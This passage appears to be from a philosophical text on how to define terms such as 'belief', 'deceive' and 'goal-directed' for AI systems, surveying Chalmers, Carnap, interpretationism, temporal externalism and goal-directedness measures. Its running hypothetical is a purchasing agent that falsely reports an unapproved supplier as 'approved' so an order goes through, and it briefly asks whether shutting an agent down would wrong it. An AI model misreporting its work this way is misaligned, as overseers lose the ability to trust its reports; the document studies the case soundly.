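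Chalmers's term "quasi-belief" serves much the same purpose. A system quasi-believes something if one can sensibly interpret its behaviour as that of a system that believes it. Chalmers stipulates this definition and leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are beliefs, though some philosophers offer the same account as a theory of belief itself. The term lets someone ask, for example, whether a model quasi-believes it is writing code for Linux or for Windows, without first discussing the nature of mind.

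However, listeners may assume an answer to the question Chalmers leaves open. *How words matter* (Koch, 2023) reviews experiments on how people learn words. In one, adult students saw three objects they could name and one they couldn't, and heard an invented word such as "dax". All the students took the word to mean the object they couldn't name. People tend to assume that a new word refers to something their existing words don't cover.

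Koch uses this to defend a proposal that Chalmers made with Andy Clark in 1998. They held that your beliefs can include facts you don't remember but can easily and reliably look up, for instance in a notebook. Koch argues that if they had coined a new word for both remembered beliefs and stored facts, people would have assumed it excluded ordinary beliefs, so it was better to stretch the word "belief". He limits the argument to cases where the wider group has more in common, in ways that help us explain and predict things, than the narrower one. Nobody yet knows whether that is true of a group that includes both people's beliefs and language models' quasi-beliefs.

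If Koch is right about how people interpret new words, many will assume that a quasi-belief is not a belief, and the engineer will seem to have won an argument that Chalmers deliberately stayed out of. If people instead drop the asterisk from "belief\*", as Schwitzgebel expects, the auditor will seem to have won. Both words are neutral by definition, but people would need regular reminders to keep using them that way.

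### The vote on "planet"

In the case of "planet", an organisation tried to settle a question of this sort by voting. Astronomers had found many icy bodies orbiting at about Pluto's distance from the Sun, and one of them, Eris, turned out to be more massive than Pluto. Nobody could say whether it was the tenth planet, because "planet" had no agreed definition. In August 2006 the International Astronomical Union, which is responsible for the official names of celestial bodies, adopted a definition with three conditions. A planet in our Solar System

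- orbits the Sun
- is massive enough for its own gravity to have pulled it into a nearly round shape
- has cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit

Pluto and Eris fail the third condition, and the Union called them "dwarf planets", which despite the name are not a type of planet.

The vote took place in Prague on the last day of the Union's general assembly. Only members in the room could vote, and a little over 400 of about 9,000 did. Even so, textbooks soon gave the number of planets as eight, and astronomers no longer had to decide again what counts as a planet each time somebody found another large icy body. But the definition does not cover planets around other stars.

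Alan Stern, who leads NASA's New Horizons mission to Pluto, rejected the definition at once, and about 300 scientists signed a petition saying they wouldn't use it. Stern and other planetary scientists, such as Philip Metzger, still reject it. They prefer to count as a planet any body that is round because of its own gravity and has never been a star, which would include Pluto, Eris and our Moon. They also complain that the third condition is vague, since thousands of asteroids share Jupiter's orbit. Defenders reply that Jupiter is vastly more massive than all those asteroids combined, whereas Pluto is one of many bodies in its region.

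If we ban the word "planet", we find that Stern and the Union agree about Pluto's size, shape and orbit but disagree about which grouping is more fruitful. The answer may depend on what one studies. The third condition matters to people who study how the Solar System formed and how its bodies affect one another's orbits. A geologist interested in mountains and glaciers has good reason to study Pluto alongside Mars, and gains little from a category that puts Mars with Jupiter.

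The vote gave astronomers an official definition of "planet", but it couldn't make one way of grouping objects the best for every purpose. A vote on "deceptive" would probably achieve less. A standards body could usefully define the word for audits and contracts, but no organisation has the standing with English speakers that the International Astronomical Union has with astronomers. Unlike "planet", "deceptive" also implies blame, so people who read that an agent met the official definition would draw conclusions about its character and its makers that no committee had voted on.

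### Suggesting the everyday meaning and denying it later

*Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) examines this difference between what a definition covers and what people hear. A word has *polysemy* if it has several related meanings, which is normal and mostly harmless. The paper criticizes what it calls *glosslighting* (from "glossary" and "gaslight"), in which a speaker defines a familiar word narrowly, benefits from its familiar meaning, and claims the narrow one when somebody objects. The table gives some of the paper's examples.

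| Word | What it suggests | The narrow meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | A vivid experience of something that isn't there | An error in the output |
| Reasoning | Thinking a problem through | Producing intermediate text before the answer |
| Alignment | Moral harmony with human values | Doing well on a stand-in, such as a model of what people prefer |
| Agent | Someone with goals and intentions, often responsible for their actions | A program that calls a model and other software in a loop |

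A well-known paper from 2022 shows how the retreat works. Jason Wei and his colleagues got language models to write out intermediate steps before answering. In the text they leave it open whether the network is "actually" reasoning, but they called the paper *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. If "reasoning" has only the narrow meaning, the title says that asking a model for intermediate text gets it to produce intermediate text. (Their actual finding, that this improves the answers, was much more interesting.)

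LaCroix and colleagues hold people responsible for how the public understands a word if they could have foreseen it, even if they didn't intend it. They don't think scare quotes or a footnote is enough of an excuse. Until the 1990s, they say, the people using such words were mostly experts, who knew the words' limits. Today investors, journalists and legislators read them too.

As a remedy, LaCroix and his co-authors recommend plain technical description, especially for the press and policymakers. They revive a suggestion from the computer scientist Drew McDermott. In 1976, when programmers were giving parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND, he advised them to use a meaningless label such as G0034 instead and see whether they could still convince anyone that the program understood something. LaCroix and his co-authors add a list of translations, in which an agent becomes a "model wrapped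 in a control loop", with memory, tools and a way of selecting tasks, and "scheming" becomes text that a model produces under certain prompts or incentives.

Some of these translations create problems of their own. "Hallucination" becomes "output divergence from training distribution", but elsewhere the paper describes an invented citation as a statistically likely sequence given the training data. The entry for introspection states that a model has no access to its internal states, which is an empirical claim and not part of the word's meaning. Technical language can also make a system sound less capable than it is, the opposite of the risk with everyday language. For example, "producing text" accurately describes what the purchasing agent did but omits that the text got an order approved.

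LaCroix and his co-authors object to giving a narrow definition to a word that carries a lot of everyday meaning, and then using it in front of people who will never see the definition. They don't oppose definition in general, since the list of translations is itself a list of definitions, and they accept that sciences normally begin with everyday words and make them more exact. They distinguish their complaint from Strawson's, because someone who glosslights keeps the old meaning and uses it alongside the new one.

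That is a strong reason not to redefine "deceive", and a somewhat weaker reason not to use "belief\*", which works as long as people keep the asterisk. A name like "agent completion unfaithfulness" is safer because it suggests very little to anyone who hasn't read the definition. But for the same reason, it wouldn't alert a manager that the agent's reports may be false.

Glosslighting can also make a system sound safer than it is. The firm selling the agent would do this if it advertised that its agent never deceives anyone, but told only customers who complained that its definition of deception requires a conscious intention to mislead. A buyer can check by replacing the word with its definition. "Our agent never consciously intends to mislead you" would not reassure anyone who wants to know whether the supplier on the form has been approved.

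## The case for arguing about real meaning

Carnap thought definitions could be more or less useful, but not correct or incorrect. If he was right, the auditor and the engineer should stop asking what deceiving really is and choose a rule for using the word. But Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace disputes about these systems to deep disagreements over the nature of language and cognition, which such a rule would not settle. People who want to keep arguing have at least four reasons, and someone can accept one without the others.

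### How chemists defined acids too early

In the 1780s Lavoisier defined acids as substances that contain oxygen. This worked for sulphuric and nitric acid, but nobody could get oxygen out of muriatic acid, although it is sour, dissolves many metals and turns litmus red. Chemists who accepted the definition concluded that muriatic acid must contain oxygen they hadn't yet found a way to remove. They named a green gas made from it "oxymuriatic acid" because they thought it contained even more oxygen.

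Humphry Davy heated charcoal white-hot in this gas. If the gas had contained oxygen, the charcoal should have combined with it, but it didn't react. In 1810 he argued that the gas was an element, which he named chlorine. Muriatic acid consists of hydrogen and chlorine, so it isn't an acid on Lavoisier's definition. Chemists kept calling it an acid and gave up the definition.

People could make the same mistake about understanding. Suppose a standards body says that an agent understands a purchasing rule if it applies the rule correctly in 95 of 100 new cases. Researchers might later find that agents reach this score through two different mechanisms, only one of which still works when the contracts change. They might also find agents that use this more robust mechanism but score 90 because they misread dates. The definition would then group two mechanisms together and exclude some agents that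 have the one that matters.

*Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) treats cognition as something science has yet to characterise. Its "cognition thesis" is that cognition can arise in systems with very different structures if their parts are arranged in the right way, and that cognitive scientists have to find out what that arrangement is. Researchers first looked for cognition in animals such as primates and dolphins, then in bees and octopuses, and recently in plants, bacteria and slime moulds. If they had begun by defining cognition as something brains do, they would have had no reason to look for it in slime moulds.

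The best reply is that a definition can be provisional. Lavoisier's was exact enough for Davy to know which result would count against it, and chemists replaced it once they had the evidence. It did mislead them for about twenty years, but a vaguer idea of acids might have taken longer to correct. The evidence ruled out Lavoisier's definition, but chemists still use more than one in its place. Depending on the reactions they study, they define an acid as a substance that gives up a hydrogen ion or as one that accepts a pair of electrons. Boron trifluoride is an acid only on the second definition.

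### Beliefs as the best explanation of behaviour

*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) describes *interpretationism*, the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. The view is related to Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, the strategy of predicting what something will do by treating it as having beliefs and goals.

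Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman defend a version they call *objective interpretationism*, and Goldstein compares beliefs to tectonic plates. We can say that plates exist because geology's best theory uses them to explain what geologists observe, and nobody concludes that they exist only "as if". Psychology explains behaviour, so beliefs exist if the best theory of behaviour includes them. The system doesn't need any particular kind of internal representation. Chalmers defines "quasi-beliefs" similarly, but Goldstein and Lederman think such states are simply beliefs. They also attribute beliefs to each conversation separately, so the purchasing agent might believe something on Monday's run that it doesn't believe on Tuesday's, although both runs use the same model.

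A puzzle about names led Lederman and Mahowald to interpretationism. Their comparison of language models to photocopiers can explain how even a new sentence gets its meaning from human texts, but new names are harder to explain this way. Suppose the purchasing agent starts calling three suppliers who always deliver late "the Friday group". No person has ever called them that, so human usage doesn't explain what the name refers to. If the agent has beliefs and intentions, the name simply refers to those three suppliers because the agent meant them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who deny that models have such intentions, would presumably say that the reader supplies the reference.

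To see how an interpretationist would treat the false report, suppose researchers rerun the task ten times. In five of the runs the true status would block the order, and the agent writes "approved". In the other five it would make no difference, and the agent gives the true status. The auditor's hypothesis is that the agent wants the order to go through and believes that the truth would stop it. Say that this gives each of the ten results a probability of 0.9. The engineer's hypothesis is that the agent writes "approved" nine times out of ten regardless, which gives the first five results a probability of 0.9 each and the others 0.1. The auditor's hypothesis then makes the results more probable by a factor of

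0.9¹⁰ / (0.9⁵ × 0.1⁵) = 9⁵ = 59,049

When a certain desire best explains what an agent does, most people would call this evidence that the agent has the desire. An interpretationist goes further and holds that having the desire consists in its best explaining enough of the agent's behaviour.

The engineer could offer a better hypothesis, such as that the agent writes whatever usually appears on forms that go through. If this predicts the same ten results, the researchers need further tests or a judgement about which explanation is simpler, and people weigh simplicity differently. Evidence about real systems is also less clear. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) find strong evidence that language models represent the world internally, but leave open whether the models' outputs are stable enough for goals to be the best explanation. Models' behaviour in games suggests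 that they may be, but Goldstein and Levinstein call the data inconclusive.

The main difficulty is whether "belief" refers to these patterns, and better data wouldn't resolve it. Lederman and Mahowald stress that interpretationism allows very simple creatures to have beliefs and does not require consciousness or intelligence. The engineer can accept that the pattern in the agent's behaviour is as real as a tectonic plate and still say that English speakers mean something more by "belief". To answer him, an interpretationist has to argue about what the word means.

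### From simple observations to a whole mind

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, start from what anybody can see ChatGPT do. If you ask it for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers correctly. If it names the wrong author for a book and you point this out, it admits the mistake and corrects itself. Cappelen and Dever take such observations as their evidence, and not a theory of mind or an account of the model's computations. They then add some principles about how mental capacities go together, including these:

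- Anything that reliably gives correct answers about a topic knows things about it, and anything that knows things believes them.
- Anything that answers questions performs speech acts, which are actions.
- Anything that performs actions has intentions.
- Anything that has intentions has the goal of carrying them out.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever conclude that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent", which can believe, desire and plan. They call this the *Whole Hog Thesis*. The thesis makes no claim about consciousness, partly because they doubt that the word refers to any single thing.

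Like Lewis's account, their argument is a problem for the head of purchasing, who thinks the agent understands things but doesn't want anything. The agent answers the question on the form about whether the supplier is approved. By the last three principles, it has therefore acted, had an intention and had a goal. She has to reject a step in the argument or change her mind.

She has some room for doubt, because Cappelen and Dever regard the principles as reasonable inferences that strong contrary evidence could defeat. If each step were 90% reliable given the one before, she could be about 73% confident (0.9³) that something that answers questions has goals. Cappelen and Dever would probably put the figure higher, because they think evidence for each capacity strengthens the case for the others.

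Sceptics often reply that a language model is just autocomplete. Cappelen and Dever call this the "Just an X" fallacy. Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is just a basketball player, and a hundred-dollar bill is valuable although it is made of dyed cotton and linen. A more careful sceptic says that text prediction explains everything the system does. Cappelen and Dever answer that if "everything" includes understanding questions, the sceptic has admitted that the system understands, and if it doesn't, the sceptic has assumed the conclusion.

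The dilemma is weaker than it looks, because a sceptic can describe what needs explaining in terms that both sides accept, such as that the word "Paris" appears after the question. This description leaves open whether the model understands. But Cappelen and Dever are right that nobody has yet produced a complete explanation of this kind for a large model.

They also deny that poor performance shows the absence of a mind. They imagine aliens with perfect memories who conclude that people have no minds because people can't recall everything that happened 742 days ago.

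The word "answer" raises a more serious problem. An automated telephone line that reads out train times reliably answers callers' questions, but hardly anyone thinks it has intentions. If ChatGPT "answers" only in the sense the telephone line does, the principles don't apply to it. If answering requires an intention, we can't simply observe that ChatGPT answers. Cappelen and Dever could reply that our knowledge of how the telephone line works is the kind of contrary evidence they allow for. But they also say that their conclusions don't depend on how ChatGPT works inside, and the engineer will ask why inner workings should count against the telephone line and not against his agent. First impressions may also be unreliable. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026), which disputes parts of their programme, accepts that people's judgements about chatbots reflect anthropomorphising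 assumptions.

### Consequences that a stipulation doesn't control

Cappelen and Dever connect the question of whether AI systems have beliefs and goals to legal personhood, liability and how far people should trust these systems. Goldstein and Levinstein add that, on one important account, harming something involves frustrating its desires, though the thing harmed may also have to be conscious. Many people therefore think that too much depends on what "believe" and "want" mean for anyone to just stipulate their meanings.

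Suppose the company stipulates that its agent "wants" an outcome if the agent keeps adjusting its steps to bring that outcome about. Someone then asks whether shutting the agent down would wrong it by frustrating what it wants. The stipulation doesn't settle this. If frustrated desires are harms, the agent's moral position depends on whether it has the kind of desires that this view of harm refers to. A broader or stricter definition of "want" wouldn't change whether the agent has interests or can be harmed.

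People also treat a word as having consequences that its definition doesn't mention. From 2005, same-sex couples in Britain could enter a civil partnership, which carried nearly all the legal rights of marriage. Parliament had defined it precisely and avoided the disputed word "marriage". Many couples still wanted to marry, partly because other people already understood and respected marriage. Similarly, a manager who reads that an agent "deceived" her may blame the agent and forget to ask who configured it, however the glossary defines the word.

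One can reply that all of this requires only facts about what the agent is like and how people react to words, which we can investigate directly without assuming that "want" or "deceive" has a hidden real meaning. The law can also assign consequences without settling what the everyday word means. Companies can own property and people can sue them, although no judge first had to find that a company has a mind. The reply works well for liability but less well for protection, because someone who asks directly whether shutting down the agent would be wrong soon needs words such as "harm" and "interest", and people disagree about those as well.

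### Arguing over how a word should be used

Suppose a newcomer at an Antarctic research station shivers and asks, "Is this cold?" Her colleague points at the thermometer and says, "This isn't cold." She can see the temperature for herself, so he is telling her how people at the station use "cold". The example comes from the philosophers David Plunkett and Tim Sundell, and Ball discusses it in *Revisionary Analysis without Meaning Change (Or, Could Women Be Analytically Oppressed?)*.

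Now suppose the station cancels outdoor work whenever it is "cold", and the newcomer disagrees. She says minus 15 is cold, and he says it isn't. Each might be speaking truly by their own standard. Sundell and Plunkett, in *Metalinguistic Negotiation*, call this a *metalinguistic negotiation*, in which speakers negotiate how to use a word, such as where to draw the line for a vague one, rather than assert conflicting things. The argument is worth having because the result decides whether people work outside. Their reasons can also be good or bad, and might include how often people get frostbite at minus 15 and how many days' work the station would lose. All of this can be true even if there is no fact about what "cold" really means that they have both missed.

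Philosophers had often used disagreement as evidence of shared meaning. If a missionary and a cannibal call very different things "good" and still disagree, it seems they must mean the same thing by the word. Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, challenge this inference, since the two might instead be negotiating over how to use "good". In a later paper, *Varieties of Metalinguistic Negotiation*, they point out that they don't have to prove any particular dispute is such a negotiation. As long as it could be, genuine disagreement doesn't establish shared meaning without further argument.

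If the auditor and the engineer are negotiating how to use "deceive" for the purchasing agent, they have a reason to keep arguing, because a definition imposed by one of them would end the discussion before the other had explained the drawbacks of that usage. But they also have a reason to expect less from the argument, because their disagreement no longer shows that one of them has the meaning of "deceive" wrong.

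Ball accepts that people sometimes negotiate about words but doubts that this explains how they argue. His example is an opponent of same-sex marriage who says that the purpose of marriage is to produce children. If the two sides mean different things by "marriage", the claim is either about the opponent's sense of the word, and supporters could accept it as irrelevant, or about the supporters' sense, and it is obviously false. Yet supporters usually dispute the claim, for instance by pointing out that elderly couples can marry. They treat it as a claim about marriage, which both sides are discussing.

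People argue about "deceive" in the same way. If the engineer says that deceiving someone requires imagining their point of view, the auditor might mention a small child who hides a broken cup and has hardly thought about what his mother will think. She won't reply that the engineer may be right in his sense of the word. But a defender of Plunkett and Sundell can explain how both remarks are relevant even if the speakers are negotiating how to use "deceive". If nearly all familiar deceivers imagine the other person's point of view, people who hear that the agent deceived someone will expect it to do so too, which is a reason not to use the word. The example of the child weakens that reason.

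The explanation may not cover every dispute. Marques argues in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do* that metalinguistic negotiations are neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values.

### What later speakers can settle

Ball has a different explanation of the marriage debate. Someone who once believed that only a man and a woman could marry may change her mind and say that she used to be wrong. If "marriage" had changed its meaning, her earlier belief wouldn't have been wrong. Ball concludes that the debate helped to fix what she had meant all along. In *Definition and dispute* (2024), Ball applies this explanation to arguments about definitions in general.

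*We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards* (Jackman, 1999) uses a case from zoology to argue for *temporal externalism*, the view that what people say later can help determine what a word refers to now. Around 1820, naturalists named a Kenyan zebra "Grant's zebra". A few years later, they named a different-looking zebra from what is now Zimbabwe "Chapman's zebra". They later discovered that the two interbreed near the Zambezi and gradually blend into each other, and decided that both were races of one species. If they had explored the Zambezi before Zimbabwe, they would probably have said that Grant's zebra lives across much of East Africa and gradually changes towards the south.

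Zebras in Kenya have striped feet and zebras in Zimbabwe don't. Jackman argues that a naturalist who said in 1820 that Grant's zebra has striped feet said something true, but that the same words would have been false if later explorers had taken a different route. The explorers didn't cause anything to happen in 1820. Jackman compares this to saying in 1995 that Bill Clinton would be re-elected, which was true because of what voters did in 1996. He thinks that if the future is open, the name's reference was unsettled in 1820, although we can now say what it referred to then.

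Not every later change in usage shows what a word meant earlier. English speakers once used "girl" for boys too, but they weren't mistaken, because the later meaning departed too far from the earlier usage. In *Temporal Externalism, Deference, and Our Ordinary Linguistic Practice* (2005), Jackman also requires the change to happen for the right sort of reason. People stopped calling whales fish because of what they learned about whales, so they can say that whales never were fish. "Zipper" was a brand name that became the general word because the brand was so successful, not because anyone discovered that other companies' fasteners had been Zippers all along.

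Suppose the manager says today that the agent deceived her. The table shows what Jackman's view would imply about her statement for each of four ways "deceive" might develop.

| How usage develops | The manager's statement today |
|---|---|
| Researchers find that false reports by agents and lies by people work in much the same way, and speakers apply "deceive" to both for this reason | True |
| Researchers find that they have little in common, and speakers stop using the word for agents for this reason | False |
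| People get used to saying that agents deceive, because it is shorter than the alternatives | The later usage doesn't make it true, because the word has changed its meaning |
| Auditors and engineers develop different usages, each with good reasons | Indeterminate |

The philosopher Jessica Brown objects that people don't treat future usage as relevant to what they mean now, and wouldn't defer to it if they knew what it was. Jackman replies that if he learned that scientists three years from now had stopped classifying some substance as a protein, he would probably conclude that it isn't one. The example doesn't settle the disagreement, since his reason might be that he expects the scientists to know more about proteins, not that their usage helps determine what "protein" means.

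*Do Semantics Properties Involve the Future?* (2024) rejects temporal externalism, arguing that it presupposes a belief about future linguistic practices and can't explain how that belief relates to the future itself. *Semantic Burden-Shifting and Temporal Externalism* (2019) defends the view only for some natural kind terms, and "deceive" may not be one.

If temporal externalism is true of "deceive", the auditor's arguments with the engineer can help settle whether she is right, provided that later speakers are persuaded by the reasons given. This is a weaker kind of discovery than Davy's. Chlorine contained no oxygen regardless of what chemists later said, whereas the reference of "Grant's zebra" depended partly on whether naturalists explored Zimbabwe or the area around the Zambezi first.

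Temporal externalism also allows for explicit definitions. Ball thinks a definition people accept late in a debate can fix what the word meant from the beginning. If a standards body defined "deceive" now, and later speakers adopted the definition because research supported it, the definition might turn out to have been correct. The body couldn't know this when it voted, and the judge hearing the company's claim has to rule before anyone can find out.

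## What "goal-directed" could mean

Researchers have defined "goal-directed" and related terms many times, even though "goal-directed" should be easier to define than "deceive". Hardly anyone outside research uses the term, so a definition has little everyday meaning to compete with, and the term doesn't imply blame. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) lists seven earlier accounts of what an agent is before adding its own. "Agent" here means something that acts for reasons, not any program that runs a model in a loop. The definitions range from broad ones, which a thermostat satisfies, to restrictive ones that may exclude everything except people and some animals.

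### Feedback that reduces an error

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) proposed one of the most liberal definitions in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, their paper grew out of wartime work on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. They studied only how an object responds to its surroundings and ignored what is inside it. In their strictest sense of "purpose", an object's behaviour is purposeful if the gap between its present state and some final state controls what it does, so that signals from the goal correct its errors.

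A torpedo that homes in on its target meets this definition. So does a thermostat, which compares the room's temperature with a set temperature and switches the heater accordingly. A clock doesn't, because its movement is orderly but doesn't lead to any final condition. A gun doesn't either, because someone can fire it at random.

The definition was fruitful in Carnap's sense. A machine that overcorrects swings further and further to either side of its target. When patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain, lift a glass of water, their hand swings in much the same way. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that the cerebellum mainly controls the feedback in purposeful movement.

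This definition works less well when the goal doesn't exist. Suppose the purchasing agent spends an hour looking for an approved supplier of a part that no approved supplier sells. No such supplier exists to send it a signal. One could say that the agent compares its results with a description of what it is looking for, but that description is inside the agent, and this definition doesn't take an agent's internals into account.

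### Behaviour that a goal predicts

Daniel Dennett's intentional stance handles this case better. We ascribe beliefs and goals to something, then predict that it will do whatever would be rational given them. A chess player can predict that a program will move its threatened queen without knowing the program's code. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) summarises Dennett's view as saying that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when this is useful for predicting its behaviour.

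A lot depends on what counts as "useful". If we say that a rock in a field wants to stay where it is, we will predict its behaviour very well, but we could do so just as well without mentioning wants. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "it wants the room to be at 20 degrees" predicts its behaviour well, but so does a one-line description of the switch.

MacDermott and colleagues turned the idea into a number, maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a goal U and a system whose behaviour is π,

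MEG(π) = max over π* of E[ Σ ( log π*(d | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here d is what the system does at each decision, s is the information it has at that point, and n is the number of options. The sum runs over all the decisions, and E is the average over the system's actual behavior. Each π* is a prediction of how something pursuing U would behave. There is one such prediction for every level of success at U, and it is as random as possible given that level of success. The measure compares the best-fitting prediction with a prediction that every option is equally likely.

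Their example is a mouse with cheese to its left or right, at random. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 90% of the time.

1. Give the mouse 1 point for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
2. Predict that it goes towards the cheese with probability e^β / (e^β + e^−β), where β stands for how reliably it pursues the points.
3. Choose the β that fits best. This is ln 3, which gives a probability of 0.9.
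4. Compare this prediction with a coin flip: 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits.

MacDermott and colleagues calculate a score of 0.19 for the 80% case, using natural logarithms. In bits, that is 0.28, and their formula gives 0.53 for 90%. A mouse that flips a coin scores 0. So does one that always goes left, because the cheese doesn't help us predict its behaviour, even though that behaviour is perfectly predictable. A mouse that avoids the cheese 90% of the time also scores 0.53, though MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could make such scores negative.

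"Measuring Goal-Directedness" proves that a system gets the maximum score if each decision has a single best option and the system always takes it. For a choice between two options, the maximum is 1 bit. The paper doesn't discuss thermostats, but a thermostat that decides correctly every minute whether the heater should be on would score 1,440 bits a day, if exactly one answer is best each time. If someone disconnects the heater, the thermostat scores 0, because a system can't be goal-directed towards something it has no influence on.

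A thermostat can outscore a mouse because the score measures how much evidence there is that a system's success isn't an accident, not how sophisticated the system is. In one of the paper's simulations, an agent had to cross a grid without falling off a cliff. Its score fell from 37.8 to 18.9 when the goal grew from one square to four, because a larger goal is easier to reach by luck. The measure is also more liberal than the intentional stance in that it compares the goal with random behaviour rather than with the one-line description of the thermostat's switch.

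The score depends heavily on which goal we test. The table gives the scores, in bits per run, of two invented agents on the reruns of the purchasing task. Each agent can write "approved" or "unapproved", and writing the truth would block the order half the time and make no difference otherwise.

| Goal | Always writes "approved" | Writes "approved" only where the truth would block the order |
|---|---|---|
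| The order goes through | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The order goes through (2 points) and the form is true (1 point) | 0 | 1 |
| The form reads "approved" | 1 | 0 |

The auditor's claim that the agent wanted the order to go through fits both agents equally well. The measure supports her over the engineer only if she adds that the agent prefers to tell the truth when it loses nothing by doing so. As the last row shows, anything that behaves predictably scores the maximum if its goal can be simply to do what it does. MacDermott and colleagues point out this limitation, and they think measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would therefore tell us little.

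### Adapting when actions have different effects

Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. This excludes a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, because the rock would stay the same if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets prices to make a profit counts as an agent, because it would set different prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

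They too use a mouse, this time on ice. The mouse ends up where it meant to go 75% of the time and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so a mouse that sets off to the right gets it 70% of the time. If the ice got worse and the mouse slid the wrong way 75% of the time, setting off to the right would succeed only 30% of the time, so a mouse that is after the cheese would learn to set off to the left.

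A thermostat fails this test. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still turn it on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They treat programs that learn by trial and error the same way. After training, the program's policy is usually fixed and wouldn't adapt, so the program alone is generally not an agent, but the training process is.

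The model inside the purchasing agent is also fixed after training, but it can read in its instructions that the form has changed and adapt during the run, much as a person would. A good test would be to reverse the effect of the word, as with the rewired heater. For example, the new form could automatically reject orders from approved suppliers because their budget has run out. If the agent's goal is to get the order through, it should now write "unapproved", whereas if it is producing boilerplate, it will still write "approved". A form on which the status has no effect would be a worse test, because an agent whose only goal is to get the order through would have no reason to change its answer.

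MacDermott and colleagues object that this definition needs someone to decide in advance which parts of a causal model describe how the world works and which describe what happens on one occasion. Two people can decide this differently when modelling the same mouse, and the procedure will find an agent in only one of their models. Kenton and colleagues accept that their results depend on which variables the modeller includes.

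### Representing the goal and consciously wanting it

Two systems can behave identically for years while aiming at different things. One purchasing agent might be trying to get orders through, while another is trying to please a manager who likes it when orders go through. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives a practical reason to examine a system's internals as well as its behaviour. As systems become more capable, good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of good aims, because a system with other aims may behave well while that is useful to it.

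Under a fourth definition, a system is goal-directed if it contains a representation of the goal that guides what it does. To test this, researchers would look for an internal state that corresponds to the goal, alter it, and see whether the system starts to pursue something else. But people can also define "representation" broadly or narrowly. Under a broad definition, a thermostat qualifies, because its dial stands for a temperature and turning it changes what the heater does. A narrower definition could exclude the thermostat by requiring the system to use its representation to choose between several ways of reaching the goal. A satnav does this when it uses a stored destination to calculate a new route after a wrong turn.

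The head of purchasing may insist on conscious wanting because nobody thinks that a satnav wants to get to Leeds. Rosenblueth and colleagues started from a similar idea, writing that the concept of purpose is based on our awareness of voluntary activity. When we lift a glass of water, we choose to bring it to our mouth, not which muscles to contract. People also usually know what they are trying to do without watching themselves do it. But the 1943 definition doesn't include this awareness.

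A definition that requires conscious wanting during the action excludes some things people do on purpose. Someone who drives home while thinking about dinner is surely heading home on purpose, even without consciously wanting to get there at that moment. A more plausible definition would require only that the system can consciously want things, which would include the driver.

The table shows how the five definitions apply to some of these examples.

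| System | Feedback | Prediction | Adaptation | Representation | Conscious wanting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock blocking a pipe | No | No | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes, but so does describing the switch | Only with its designers | Only if the dial counts | No |
| Satnav | Yes | Yes | Yes, if its map shows the change | Yes | No |
| Purchasing agent | Yes, if it corrects its steps | Depends on the reruns | Depends on the reruns | Unknown until someone looks | Disputed |
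| Person | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The definitions don't get steadily stricter. On a liberal view of representation, the thermostat fails the third but meets the fourth.

### Whether language models use the abilities they have

A low MEG score can mean that a system isn't trying or that it isn't able. Imagine two mice that both find the cheese 70% of the time. One has a poor sense of smell and can't do better. The other could find it 95% of the time but often doesn't bother. Both score 0.12 bits. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted to tell such cases apart, so they defined goal-directedness as the share of its ability that a system uses towards a given goal:

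GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

Random choice finds the cheese 50% of the time, so the first mouse scores 0.2/0.2 = 1 and the second scores 0.2/0.45 = 0.44.

They tested eight language models in March and April 2025 on four tasks with three to five simulated blocks:

- Build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The model doesn't know the heights, but it can measure each block as often as it likes, with random errors of about 10%.
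- Given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers as nearly equal as possible.
- Do the same and then build the towers, while the environment sometimes replaces an action with a random one or inserts an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.
- Build two equal towers without knowing the heights.

To estimate a model's capability, the researchers tested it separately on parts of the task, such as finding the height of one block. They then simulated how well it would do on the full task if it did each part as well as it had in those tests.

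Most models fell short of this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and the results were too uncertain to show whether they fell short. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower without taking them.

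The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about a model. This order differed from a ranking by ability. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified pair of towers, but did no better than the others when they also had to work out which towers to build. On the first task, telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but they remained well below what it was capable of.

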